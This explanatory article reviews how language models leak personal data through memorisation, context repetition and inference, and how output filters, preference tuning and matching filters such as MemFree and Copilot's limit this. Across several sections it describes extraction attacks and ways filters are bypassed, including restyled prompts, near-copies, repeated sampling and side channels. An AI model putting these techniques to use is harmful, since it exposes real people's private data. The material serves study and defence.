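# Output filters, preference tuning and watermarks as protections against leaks of personal data from generative AI models

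## How generative models disclose personal data, and where the three controls act

Generative AI models produce text or images that resemble their training data. Much of that data comes from the web and contains details about real people, and a model can reveal some of those details to strangers. Developers use three controls to limit this. An output filter is a program outside the model that checks the model's output and blocks or masks some of it before the user sees it. Preference tuning is further training that teaches the model to give answers that people or another model rate highly, including refusals. A watermark is a statistical pattern, added to a model's output or to documents that may become training data, that a detector can find later. How much each control can limit disclosure depends on how the personal data got into the output.

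### Why models memorise

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the actual next token. Training minimises −log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i, where f is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model would get the best possible score on this objective by storing what followed every prefix in its training text.

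A model lowers its loss mostly by learning patterns that hold across many texts, such as grammar. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict its last digits only if it has stored them.

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a piece of its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a testable definition, under which a string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that preceded it in the training data. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this verbatim memorisation from approximate memorisation, in which the model reproduces the text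 with small changes. Most studies test only for exact matches, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023). The memorisation rates these studies report are therefore lower bounds, which can matter for personal data because a model that changes the spacing of a phone number still discloses it.

Developers cannot simply remove memorisation, because a model needs it to answer questions such as what the capital of Rhode Island is. Neel and Chang also describe theoretical results in which a learner facing many rare cases has to memorise some of them to be accurate at all.

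Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract training data from a large language model, in work presented at a security conference in 2021. They queried OpenAI's GPT-2 and recovered 604 distinct pieces of its training text, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 leaked this text even though it showed little sign of overfitting, which most researchers had until then blamed for such leaks.

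Models are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this on real contact details from the Enron emails, a public archive of about half a million messages that is part of the training data of several open models. They collected 315,000 outputs from seven such models and checked every email address in them against the archive. The models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more (26.9%). The rate stayed nearly flat through 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern.

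An address copied into hundreds of messages may differ from a rare one in other ways too, so those counts alone do not prove that repetition is the cause. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of repetition by inserting invented biographies into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights and randomly choosing how many copies of each to include, up to 256. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-weight model could pick out a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy if the tester supplied most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was considerably lower when the tester supplied only the name. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus five times larger, and the models' memory of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. The models also memorised some kinds of detail more readily than others, so a model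 may hold a person's email address but not their occupation, or the reverse. Commercial models are larger and learn from far more text, so the figure of 16 should not carry over to them, though the direction of each effect probably does.

Larger models memorise more of their training data. Carlini and colleagues (2022) tested open models of 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the same collection of text. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that the model completed word for word. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a similar-sized model that had been trained on them. Makhlouf and colleagues found the same trend with real contact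 details. With one type of query, a model of 160 million weights produced 6 real email addresses in 5,000 outputs, and a model of 1.4 billion weights from the same family produced 263.

### Three routes of disclosure

Recall of training data is one way for personal data to reach a user. A model can also repeat details from its context to someone who should not have them, even if it has memorised nothing. The user may have pasted a colleague's medical letter into the conversation, or the system may have fetched a web page or a customer record. Third, a model can infer something about a person from clues that do not state it. Makhlouf and colleagues had models guess attributes such as age and location from 525 synthetic conversations, and within a model family the larger versions usually guessed better.

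The boundary between recall and inference is blurred. A model that has learned how a company forms its email addresses can produce a correct one without having stored it. Makhlouf and colleagues count this as a leak because it still exposes a real person's address.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, add two routes to these. Stored conversations can leak from the company that runs the service, without the model playing a direct part, and a system with web search can assemble scattered facts about someone. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a page's code, and pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions. They also found that, of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of conversations. Less than 8% dealt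 with context leakage by AI agents, inference and aggregation combined. Most tests of filters, tuning and watermarks likewise concern recall of training data, and some concern repetition from context.

### What counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The definition covers indirect identification as well, for example through location or through facts about someone's health or social identity. Ireland's regulator, in the Data Protection Commission's *What is personal data?*, adds that unclear cases need an assessment one by one. The European Commission has proposed to change the definition in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Digital Omnibus*, urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly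 narrow the concept, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording in their negotiating position. (Whether a model that has memorised someone's details itself contains personal data is a separate legal question.)

No program can apply a definition like that directly, so tests look for a fixed list of items, usually called PII (personally identifiable information). The list can be very short. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of the text collections used to train models, looked for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, and found 70.2 million phone numbers in one collection. A sentence saying that the only dentist in a named village was treated for depression is clearly personal data, but it contains none of these three items.

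Lists also err in the other direction, by flagging information that people want to share. A florist who puts a phone number on the shopfront wants strangers to have it, so a chatbot that gives it out helps the business. If the florist retires, closes the shop and keeps the line at home, a chatbot that gives out the number sends strangers to a private person. A detector that looks for digits will treat both cases the same. The 2020 paper by Carlini and colleagues describes this difference using contextual integrity, the idea that a disclosure violates privacy when it takes information out of the context for which someone shared it. Half of the 32 pieces of contact information they recovered from GPT-2 belonged to businesses.

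### Where the controls act

Two of the main alternatives to the three controls work before or during the original training. One is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. Xiong and colleagues report one comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. But removing duplicate documents misses repeats within a single page, and removing identical passages misses the same fact in different words. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on differently worded versions of each biography, testers could still recover the details. At high repeat counts, testers who prompted the 8-billion-weight model with only a name recovered more after this training than after training on exact copies.

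Differential privacy changes the training procedure to put a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the model. This is the strongest guarantee available, but it reduces accuracy and increases computing time. The limit also applies to single records, so it gives weaker protection to details such as a person's phone number, which may appear in many records.

Preference tuning comes after the model has learned from its main training text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods change the model's weights and can make it more likely to refuse a request for a home address than to disclose the address. However, the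 address may still be in the weights, and an attack on ChatGPT in 2023 extracted memorised text despite the tuning.

An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts on the finished output. Personal-data detectors look for items such as names and phone numbers, whatever their source, so in principle they can catch both text recalled from training data and details repeated from the context. Matching filters block text that also occurs in the training data, so they cannot catch text repeated from a pasted medical letter unless that letter is also in the training data. Both kinds of filter can miss inferences, because a statement such as "she is probably pregnant" need not match any training document or contain any item that a detector looks for.

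Watermarks do not remove personal data from a model's output, so a watermarked answer that contains a phone number still discloses it. They provide evidence afterwards that a text came from a particular model or, when placed in training documents, that a developer trained on those documents.

### How to read a failure rate

A filter's accuracy is measured by its recall and precision. Recall (here unrelated to a model's recall of training data) is the share of personal data items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the items it catches that are personal data. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 phone numbers and a detector masks 90 strings, 80 of which are phone numbers. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 89%, and 20 numbers reach the user.

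A filter's precision depends heavily on what the tester counts as a correct detection. In one set of tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model wrote an average of 1,632 distinct strings in the form of an email address per 5,000 outputs, and only 27 of them matched addresses in the Enron emails it had trained on. A filter that masked all 1,632 would have perfect precision at detecting strings that look like email addresses, but under 2% at detecting leaked Enron addresses. Some of the other strings may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the training data, which the researchers did not check. Counting every masked string as a prevented leak will still overstate what the filter achieved.

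The bypass rate is the share of cases in which protected content gets past a control, so it means little unless the cases are specified. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on 50 protected phone numbers and obtains 10 of them, once each, the bypass rate is 1% of attempts and 20% of numbers. Extraction rates also depend on what is counted. The 604 pieces of text extracted from GPT-2 were 33.5% of the 1,800 candidates that the researchers inspected and 0.1% of the 600,000 samples they generated. In a 2022 paper, Carlini and colleagues put the same 604 pieces at 0.00000015% of the training set. None of these three figures gives the chance that the model will disclose a particular person's details.

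An attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per try, this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 tries and just over 95% after 299.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to measure memorisation. The usual test queries the model once, takes the most likely token at each step, and records whether the output matches the training passage. In one of the paper's examples, that test missed a passage that the model would produce with a probability of 16.2% when sampling tokens at random, so a user would need about six queries on average to get it. Across 10,000 Enron emails, the usual test extracted 1.3% from a mid-sized model,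 while the highest rate under repeated sampling was 9.04%. The model almost never produced emails it had not trained on, even after tens of thousands of queries, so luck does not explain the difference. The rate under repeated sampling is usually the relevant one for personal data, because someone who collects fifty candidate phone numbers can dial them all.

The same results suggest that limiting queries gives some protection. When extraction is defined as a 99.9% chance of getting the text, the rate for that model stayed below the one-try rate until the number of queries passed 169, and it was close to zero with fewer than ten queries.

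The formula fits a model that samples a fresh answer each time, but it fits many filters less well. A filter with fixed rules treats the same string the same way on every try, so an attacker gains from repetition only if the form of the output changes between tries.

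## Benchmark tests of filters that detect personal data

A personal-data detector is designed to find the words in a text that identify someone. Unlike a filter that compares output with training text, it needs only the text being checked, so a developer can run the same detector on chatbot answers, log files or old emails. Most published tests use documents such as log files and emails, and few use answers from a working chatbot.

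The simplest detectors are pattern rules, which might mask anything that contains an @ sign or any run of 12 to 19 digits. Rules are fast, and a developer can see exactly why one fired. However, they work only for items with a regular form, which names lack. For example, "Mark" can be a name or a verb.

Trained classifiers learn to distinguish personal data from other text using labelled examples. Some assign one label to a whole text, while others label every token, so the filter can mask a name and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A classifier can use the surrounding words to tell "Mark called" from "mark the box", but it detects only the categories in its training examples.

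Developers can also use a second language model as a judge. They describe in plain words what counts as private, and the judge decides whether the output contains it. They can change the definition by editing the instructions, without retraining the model. However, judges are slow. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026), in *ASIRF*, measured about five seconds per text for a detector built on a mid-sized language model. A judge can also leak data itself. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found during development that their judge tended to echo its instructions and write too much, so they restricted it to a fixed answer format.

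### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token-labelling classifier that is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI (2026) explains its design in a model card, the technical description published with the model. The developers started with a small language model that predicted the next token. They replaced its output layer so that it labels every token, and they let it use the words on both sides of a token instead of only the words before it.

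The filter detects eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the first token of an item, a middle token, the last token, and a single-token item. A background label for all other tokens brings the total to 33. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", if each word is one token, "Ben" should be labeled as the first token of a name, "Morgan" as the last token of a name, and "lives" and "at" as background.

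The model scores all 33 labels for every token in one pass over the text. Picking the top label for each token separately can give an impossible sequence, such as a name that starts and never ends. The Viterbi algorithm is therefore used to search for the valid sequence with the best score.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model gives "Ben" a score of 0.5 as the first token of a name, 0.4 as a one-token name and 0.1 as background. It gives "Morgan" 0.45 as the last token of a name and 0.5 as background. The highest-scoring labels for the two words are "first token of a name" and "background", but the second cannot directly follow the first. The two highest-scoring valid sequences are a two-token name, at 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, and a one-token name followed by background, at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The filter therefore chooses the two-token name and masks both words.

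Users can shift this balance with settings that raise or lower the score for starting, continuing or ending an item. If a user cut the scores of two-token names by a fifth, the one in the example would fall to 0.18 and "Morgan" would stay visible. Settings that favour longer and more frequent items raise recall and usually lower precision.

Privacy Filter is a general redaction tool. In its release statement, OpenAI recommends it for training data, search indexes, logs and review, and says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own "privacy-preserving workflows". Neither the statement nor the model card describes it as the filter on ChatGPT's answers. An earlier overview by OpenAI (2025) describes an in-house tool of the same name for masking training data, and lists trained refusals as the control on private information in outputs. The scores below therefore measure how well a current detector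 finds personal data in text, but do not directly measure how often ChatGPT leaks such data.

### Scores with and without a clue

OpenAI's headline result is an F1 score of 0.974 on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of invented texts in six languages. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. In this test, precision and recall were calculated over tokens. The score was 0.960 before OpenAI's main correction of the labels.

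That correction could only raise the filter's score. The developers took the items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and used GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, to identify which were personal data. It identified about 10,000, and the developers stopped counting those as errors. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, so the correction is probably sound. For items that the benchmark had labelled but the filter had not flagged, GPT-5.4's classifications matched people's only 85% of the time, and the developers left those labels unchanged.

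A second set of tests is more informative about chatbots. The developers generated short English texts in which a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the item or after it, and others that consisted of the item alone. The filter's recall depended heavily on that clue:

| Type of item | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
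| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is easy to recognize because little else contains an @ sign, but a string of ten digits on its own could be a phone number, an order number or a part code.

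At the table's rates for catching whole numbers, the filter would miss about 81 of 1,000 private phone numbers if each chatbot reply introduced its number as a phone number, and about 682 if the replies contained only the digits. Digits-only replies are realistic because a user may ask for someone's number and get just the digits in response. The clue is then in the question, which is missing from the input of a filter that checks only the answer. Giving the filter the question as well should restore some of the clue, but in another of OpenAI's tests, recall fell as more text came between an item and the sentence that explained it.

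Recall also depends on how the item is presented. It was 0.674 when digits were spelled out as words, 0.631 when the item contained unusual spacing, and 0.687 when the text described the item as something harmless. OpenAI did not test the same items in ordinary form, so the exact size of the drop is unknown.

The filter is weaker in languages outside the benchmark. In a test with a clue before each item, its recall was 0.956 in English and ranged from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 (Korean) in 11 other languages. The English figure conflicts with the 0.863 in the table, which comes from the same type of test with the same number of examples, so the differences between languages are more reliable than the scores themselves. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside evaluation on 32 benchmarks, found a much larger gap for names in encyclopaedic text, with an F1 of 0.397 in English, 0.038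 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Such texts are largely about public figures, whose names the filter is designed to leave visible. That would lower the scores in every language, but it does not obviously explain why Farsi and Ukrainian scored so much lower than English.

### Filters on reasoning traces

Ahrend and colleagues tested detectors on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a language model can produce before its answer. A trace may repeat a personal detail that the answer omits and end up in logs that other people read.

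The researchers put an invented personal detail into a conversation and then asked the model for it. They used 11 types of detail, from job titles to card numbers, and ran 100 trials of each on six models: Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral. On average, the models repeated the detail in 52.3% of trials when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The researchers counted every repetition as a leak, on the assumption that an assistant should not restate personal data. This standard is strict because the user had supplied the detail and then asked for it back.

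The team then ran several filters, which they call gatekeepers, on the step-by-step replies. The shares below combine the results for all six models. GLiNER2 is a small classifier that searches for the kinds of item the developer specifies. The word-based classifier labels each reply as a whole, using its words and word pairs.

| Gatekeeper | All leaks caught | Email addresses | Names | Phone numbers |
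|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 39% | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| Word-based classifier | 34% | 84% | 1% | 7% |
| GLiNER2 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Language model as judge (o4-mini) | 49% | 73% | 26% | 68% |

The rule for email addresses looked for an @ sign, which every email address has, so it caught all 544 leaked addresses. There was no rule for names, and the rules caught none of the 584 that leaked. The rule for phone numbers looked for a plus sign, which would explain why it missed about half of them.

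Claude Opus did much better than o4-mini as a judge, with an average recall of 0.848, but its recall varied with the model that had written the text. It caught over 99% of leaks from Llama 3.3 but only about 52% of those from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that leaks from DeepSeek-R1 are harder to detect because the model rewords personal details within long reasoning traces. A judge's recall on one model's output is therefore a poor guide to its recall on another's.

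GLiNER2's row in the table above is less certain than the others because the paper's summary differs from its detailed results, which the table uses. In the summary, GLiNER2 has an average recall of 0.560 and an average unweighted F1 of 0.544. In the detailed results, its recall is between 0.90 and 0.99 for each model, and its unweighted F1 is between 0.81 and 0.99. The two are consistent on a score that gives riskier details more weight.

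If the detailed results are right, part of GLiNER2's high recall came from flagging too much. DeepSeek-R1 leaked a card number in 1 of 100 trials. GLiNER2 caught it, but its F1 score for card numbers on that model was 0.020, which means it also flagged nearly all of the 99 clean replies. For phone numbers, DeepSeek-R1 leaked in 50 trials and GLiNER2 flagged all 100 replies. Some of the "clean" replies may have contained an altered number, because a reply counted as a leak only if it repeated the detail exactly, ignoring spacing and capital letters. Most other models gave few clean replies that could be flagged by mistake, so the high scores there are weak evidence about over-blocking. GLiNER2 and the judges were also given the type of detail to look for in each reply, while a filter on a live chatbot would have to look for all types.

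Ahrend and colleagues conclude that no gatekeeper is best for every model. The results for the Opus judge support this, but the ranking on DeepSeek-R1 is fragile. The paper's main score gives card numbers and social security numbers nine times the weight of names. On DeepSeek-R1, the pattern rules score 0.637 and GLiNER2 scores 0.619, but card numbers account for about a quarter of the score, and their contribution depends on one leaked number and GLiNER2's false alarms. Without card numbers, GLiNER2 would score 0.81 and the rules 0.52.

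### The cost of blocking too much

A developer who worries mainly about leaks will accept many false alarms. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on filtering the data that AI agents attach to payments, defends this choice. Its filter wrongly flagged 21 pieces of text as names, for a precision of 0.894. The paper calls these errors the right kind of failure, because an operator can retry a delayed payment but cannot take back a leaked identity number.

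That argument is weaker when nobody can tell what the filter removed. *PRvL* (2025), a study of redaction by language models, gives an example in which the model masks the name of a restaurant, apparently because of its capital letters, so a reader who wanted to know where to eat loses the answer. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, the developers of a medical messaging tool deliberately set their filter to mask too much, and it removed the names of some medicines from patients' messages. They thought this could have made the AI's draft replies worse but did not measure the effect. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of 11 language models, every gain in security came with some loss in the usefulness of the text.

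Over-blocking is difficult to measure because the result depends on what the benchmark's labels leave out. On English customer-support texts, Uppala measured a precision of 0.462 for Privacy Filter, so more than half of what it masked counted as an error. But Uppala required exact boundaries, so masking one word too many counted as a false alarm even if the filter had found the right item. On medical and legal texts from the SPY benchmark, precision was about 0.32. SPY labels only the personal data of the text's author, so correctly masking a doctor's phone number counts as an error. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY for this reason.

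Benchmarks can also make over-blocking look rarer than it would be in use, since nearly every text in them contains personal data. Suppose a filter catches 92% of private phone numbers and wrongly flags 2% of clean texts. On a benchmark of 10,000 texts, 9,000 of which contain a private number, it makes 8,280 correct catches and 20 false alarms, so its precision (the share of flagged texts that do contain a private number) is 99.8%. On a chatbot where only 100 of 10,000 answers contain a private number, the same filter makes 92 correct catches and 198 false alarms, so its precision is 32%. Some of the false alarms would block answers that people want, such as a shop's phone number.

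Privacy Filter is meant to separate private from public information, and OpenAI has also trained an internal version that labels the two separately. Context could help such a detector tell a florist's shop number from a private one. It would not help if the florist had retired and kept the number for personal use, because the old web page would still describe it as the shop's.

### From benchmark scores to live use

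Invented text lets researchers decide where every item goes and change one thing at a time, as OpenAI did with clues, without exposing anyone's data. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that Privacy Filter is much worse at detecting bare phone numbers than bare email addresses, but much weaker evidence of how many phone numbers it would miss in a real product.

A filter's score can differ between evaluators even on the same benchmark. On PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI measured Privacy Filter's recall as 0.98, Uppala as 0.85, and Priyadarshini and Ghanem as 0.80. The teams used different rules to match items, and OpenAI left out labels that fitted none of its eight categories. OpenAI's models also wrote the texts for the clue tests and settled the disputed labels on the main benchmark. None of this is improper, but it means OpenAI's definition of personal data shaped the filter and much of the testing.

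Scores fell sharply when outside researchers tested the filter using their own definitions of sensitive items. Priyadarshini and Ghanem generated new texts, on which Privacy Filter's recall was 0.270 for finance and 0.206 for healthcare. Their own detector, which was built on a language model and looked up definitions of sensitive items for each field, reached 0.801 and 0.761 at best. The comparison favours their detector because they also made the test texts and supplied the definitions, but it still shows that a fixed list of categories can miss many sensitive items. Retraining can partly fix this. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 on SPY from 0.545 to 0.962 by training it further on a tenth of SPY's training texts.

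The ranking of detectors can also change with the benchmark. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter had a higher F1 than GPT-4o on PII-Masking-300k (0.855 against 0.543) but a lower one on SPY's medical texts (0.464 against 0.702).

More realistic documents are harder for filters. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand, about half of them based on real ones. A typical document had 108 labelled pieces of text, compared with three to seven in three widely used synthetic benchmarks. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best large language models scored 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards masking private items and penalises masking safe text.

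The researchers also asked 85 people to redact parts of these documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the items that the researchers had labelled as always private, but only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depended on context. Some masked nearly all of the context-dependent items, and others masked hardly any. Such items have no agreed list of correct answers, so a filter's recall depends on whose judgement the tester adopts.

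In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested detectors on real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing names or any mention of race, and the researchers build a tool called bc2 that removes both from the reports. They ran several tools on 1,067 reports and used GPT-5.5 to look for missed names, correcting its judgments with a sample of human ones. At least one name remained in 66.6% of reports after Privacy Filter and in 71.3% after Presidio, an older Microsoft tool that combines rules with a name classifier. A tool based on GPT-5.4 left at least one name in 22.8%, and bc2, which uses GPT-4.1 with instructions written for police reports, did so in 2.1%. The 2.1% is probably too favourable, because the researchers had lowered it from 11.1% by improving bc2's instructions, partly by studying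 its errors on the same reports.

Names were among the easiest items in OpenAI's clue tests. Much of the gap between that result and the two-thirds failure rate could come from counting a whole report as a failure if any name gets through. If a report mentions names 20 times and a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each mention, its chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At least one name then gets through in about 64% of such reports. The rate per report may be more relevant to the person whose name remains.

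Prosecutors' offices used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025 and reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports it processed. In the researchers' own test, even the latest version left a name, a mention of race or a physical description in 3.3% of reports. Many of the misses in that test were borderline, which may explain some of the difference. Readers of filtered text also probably overlook some of what the filter missed, or notice it and do not report it.

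## Experiments on filters that match output against the training data

A matching filter blocks any output that also occurs in the training data, whether that is a home address or a software licence. Unlike a personal-data detector, it does not have to recognise a name to block it, and it needs no definition of personal data. However, the filter must search hundreds of gigabytes of text while the model generates output, and its developer must decide how much overlap counts as a match.

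### MemFree decoding

The simplest matching filter checks the finished answer against the training data and runs the model again if it finds a match. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) calls this retroactive censoring and describes two weaknesses. If the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, it may produce the same passage on every run, and the user gets no answer. If an answer starts with memorised text and then departs from the original, the whole answer has no match in the training data, so the filter lets the memorised part through.

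Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks every token before adding it to the answer. The developer first stores all the sequences that the filter should block, each 10 tokens long in their experiments. When the model selects a token, the program joins it to the nine before it, which may include words from the user's question, and checks whether the resulting sequence is in the store. If it is, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model selects again from the remaining tokens until one passes.

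Suppose a filter blocks any four-word sequence stored from the training data, which contains "Ben lives in Leeds". A model that had written "Ben lives in" could not add "Leeds", but it could add "north Leeds", because neither "Ben lives in north" nor "lives in north Leeds" is stored.

### The Bloom filter

The lookup has to be fast, and a full copy of the training data would take too much memory. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items a program has added without storing the items themselves. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions that each turn an item into a position in the row. To add a sequence, the program computes its positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. If any of them is 0, the sequence was never added. If all of them are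 1, it probably was, but other sequences may have set the same bits by coincidence.

A Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence, but it sometimes flags one that it does not hold. With m bits, N stored items and k hash functions, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kN/m). The filter wrongly flags a new item if all k bits selected by the hash functions are 1, which happens with probability about (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k. With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so just over half of the bits are 1, and the false-positive rate is about 0.503⁷, or 0.8%.

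Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of about 1%, which takes 9.6 bits per sequence. They built their filter from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. Storing every 10-token sequence would have taken 40.5 GB. They stored only those that occur at least 10 times, since models mostly memorise repeated text, and this filter took 1.6 GB. The two sizes imply that it held about 1.3 billion of some 34 billion distinct sequences, or 4%. One processor core could perform 10,000 lookups in 50 milliseconds.

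An error rate of 1% adds up because the filter runs at every token. In a 50-token answer that contains no stored sequence, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. In ordinary prose, a false alarm usually makes the model replace one word with another likely one. In a phone number, it could change a digit, and a user who asked for a shop's number would get a wrong one with no sign that the filter had changed it.

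Correct matches can also block text that a model should be able to write. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard language tests against their filter. They found that 89% of the reference summaries of US bills contained at least one stored sequence, often part of the long name of a statute, so a model with the filter could not have written those summaries exactly. The problem was worst in Russian, where 43% of the 10-token sequences in one test set were in the filter. GPT-Neo, the model family they tested, splits Russian words into many tokens, so 10 tokens cover only a few words.

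### Exact copies and near-copies

MemFree guarantees that the model never outputs a sequence that is in the store. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original. The largest model completed more than 12,000 passages word for word without the filter and 4 with it. Those four occurred fewer than 10 times in the Pile, so their sequences were not in the store.

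Near-copies were harder to prevent. The researchers measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that counts shared words and short runs of words. The filter lowered the average similarity to the original, especially for passages repeated many times in the training data. The average stayed near 0.6 regardless of model size. But most outputs passed the filter with fewer than 5 of 50 tokens changed, and some of them still read as copies. A model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue with the original text.

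Many of the filter's clearest failures were lists of numbers, which is a bad sign for personal data. Changing one digit makes a single phone number wrong, but if the filter forces one change in every ten tokens of a long list, many of the numbers could remain intact.

Ippolito and colleagues also measured how many near-copies the models wrote without the filter. When they counted every output with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorised, the number of memorised passages rose, and in the worst case doubled. They chose the threshold by reading examples and warn that it can overcount or undercount memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also reports substantially more memorisation than exact matching shows, using a different method that calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model produces a near-copy.

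### GitHub Copilot's filter, then and now

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was the first widely used product whose matching filter outside researchers tested. In 2022 users could choose to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that the filter stopped Copilot from completing a well-known function when they asked for it plainly, but when they asked for the same code in a different style, Copilot wrote the memorised code in that style. Some memorised text also got past the filter without a request for a change of style, because Copilot made small copying errors. The published examples show that the filter could fail, but not how often.

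They also tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model without such a filter, would still reproduce memorised text when the formatting of the prompt changed. When prompted with the original text, one version completed 30 of 42 open-source licences almost word for word. With changed formatting, it completed between 13 and 25. The outputs kept the new formatting, so an exact comparison would have missed them. A filter could catch these cases by removing the formatting before it compares texts, but that would not help with renamed variables or reworded sentences.

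The filter now works in much the same way. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Users still choose whether to block matches or see them with a link to the source. If they block matches, GitHub hides near matches as well as exact ones in most Copilot products. GitHub also promised to hide near matches in 2022, when the restyled code got through. Salva says in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that about 1% of suggestions match public code, and that matches are far more common when a developer has just started a file and the model has little context.

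GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that the agent, which writes code in the background without supervision, does not support the setting that blocks matches. Even if a user has chosen to block them, the agent delivers the matching code and highlights it in a log.

The index also differs from the training data. GitHub refreshes it every few months and warns that it may leave out code that someone has since deleted. If a person deletes a file containing their home address from a public repository, the file may therefore disappear from the index too, while a model that has already trained on it can still reproduce the address. The index covers only public repositories, but since April 2026 GitHub may also train models on the conversations of individual subscribers who have not opted out.

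Salva describes a separate Copilot control for personal data, which cuts off responses containing email addresses, IP addresses or login credentials. It detects personal data rather than matching output against the training data.

### What a blocked answer reveals

A matching filter can leak information by blocking output. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) reason that if the filter blocks every sequence in the training data, any sequence that appears in an answer cannot have been in that data.

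It is harder to tell why a text fails to appear, because either the filter blocked it or the model would not have written it anyway. Where users could switch the filter off, the researchers compared the model's output with and without it. Where the filter was permanent, they made the text so likely in context that a capable model would almost certainly write it unless the filter blocked it.

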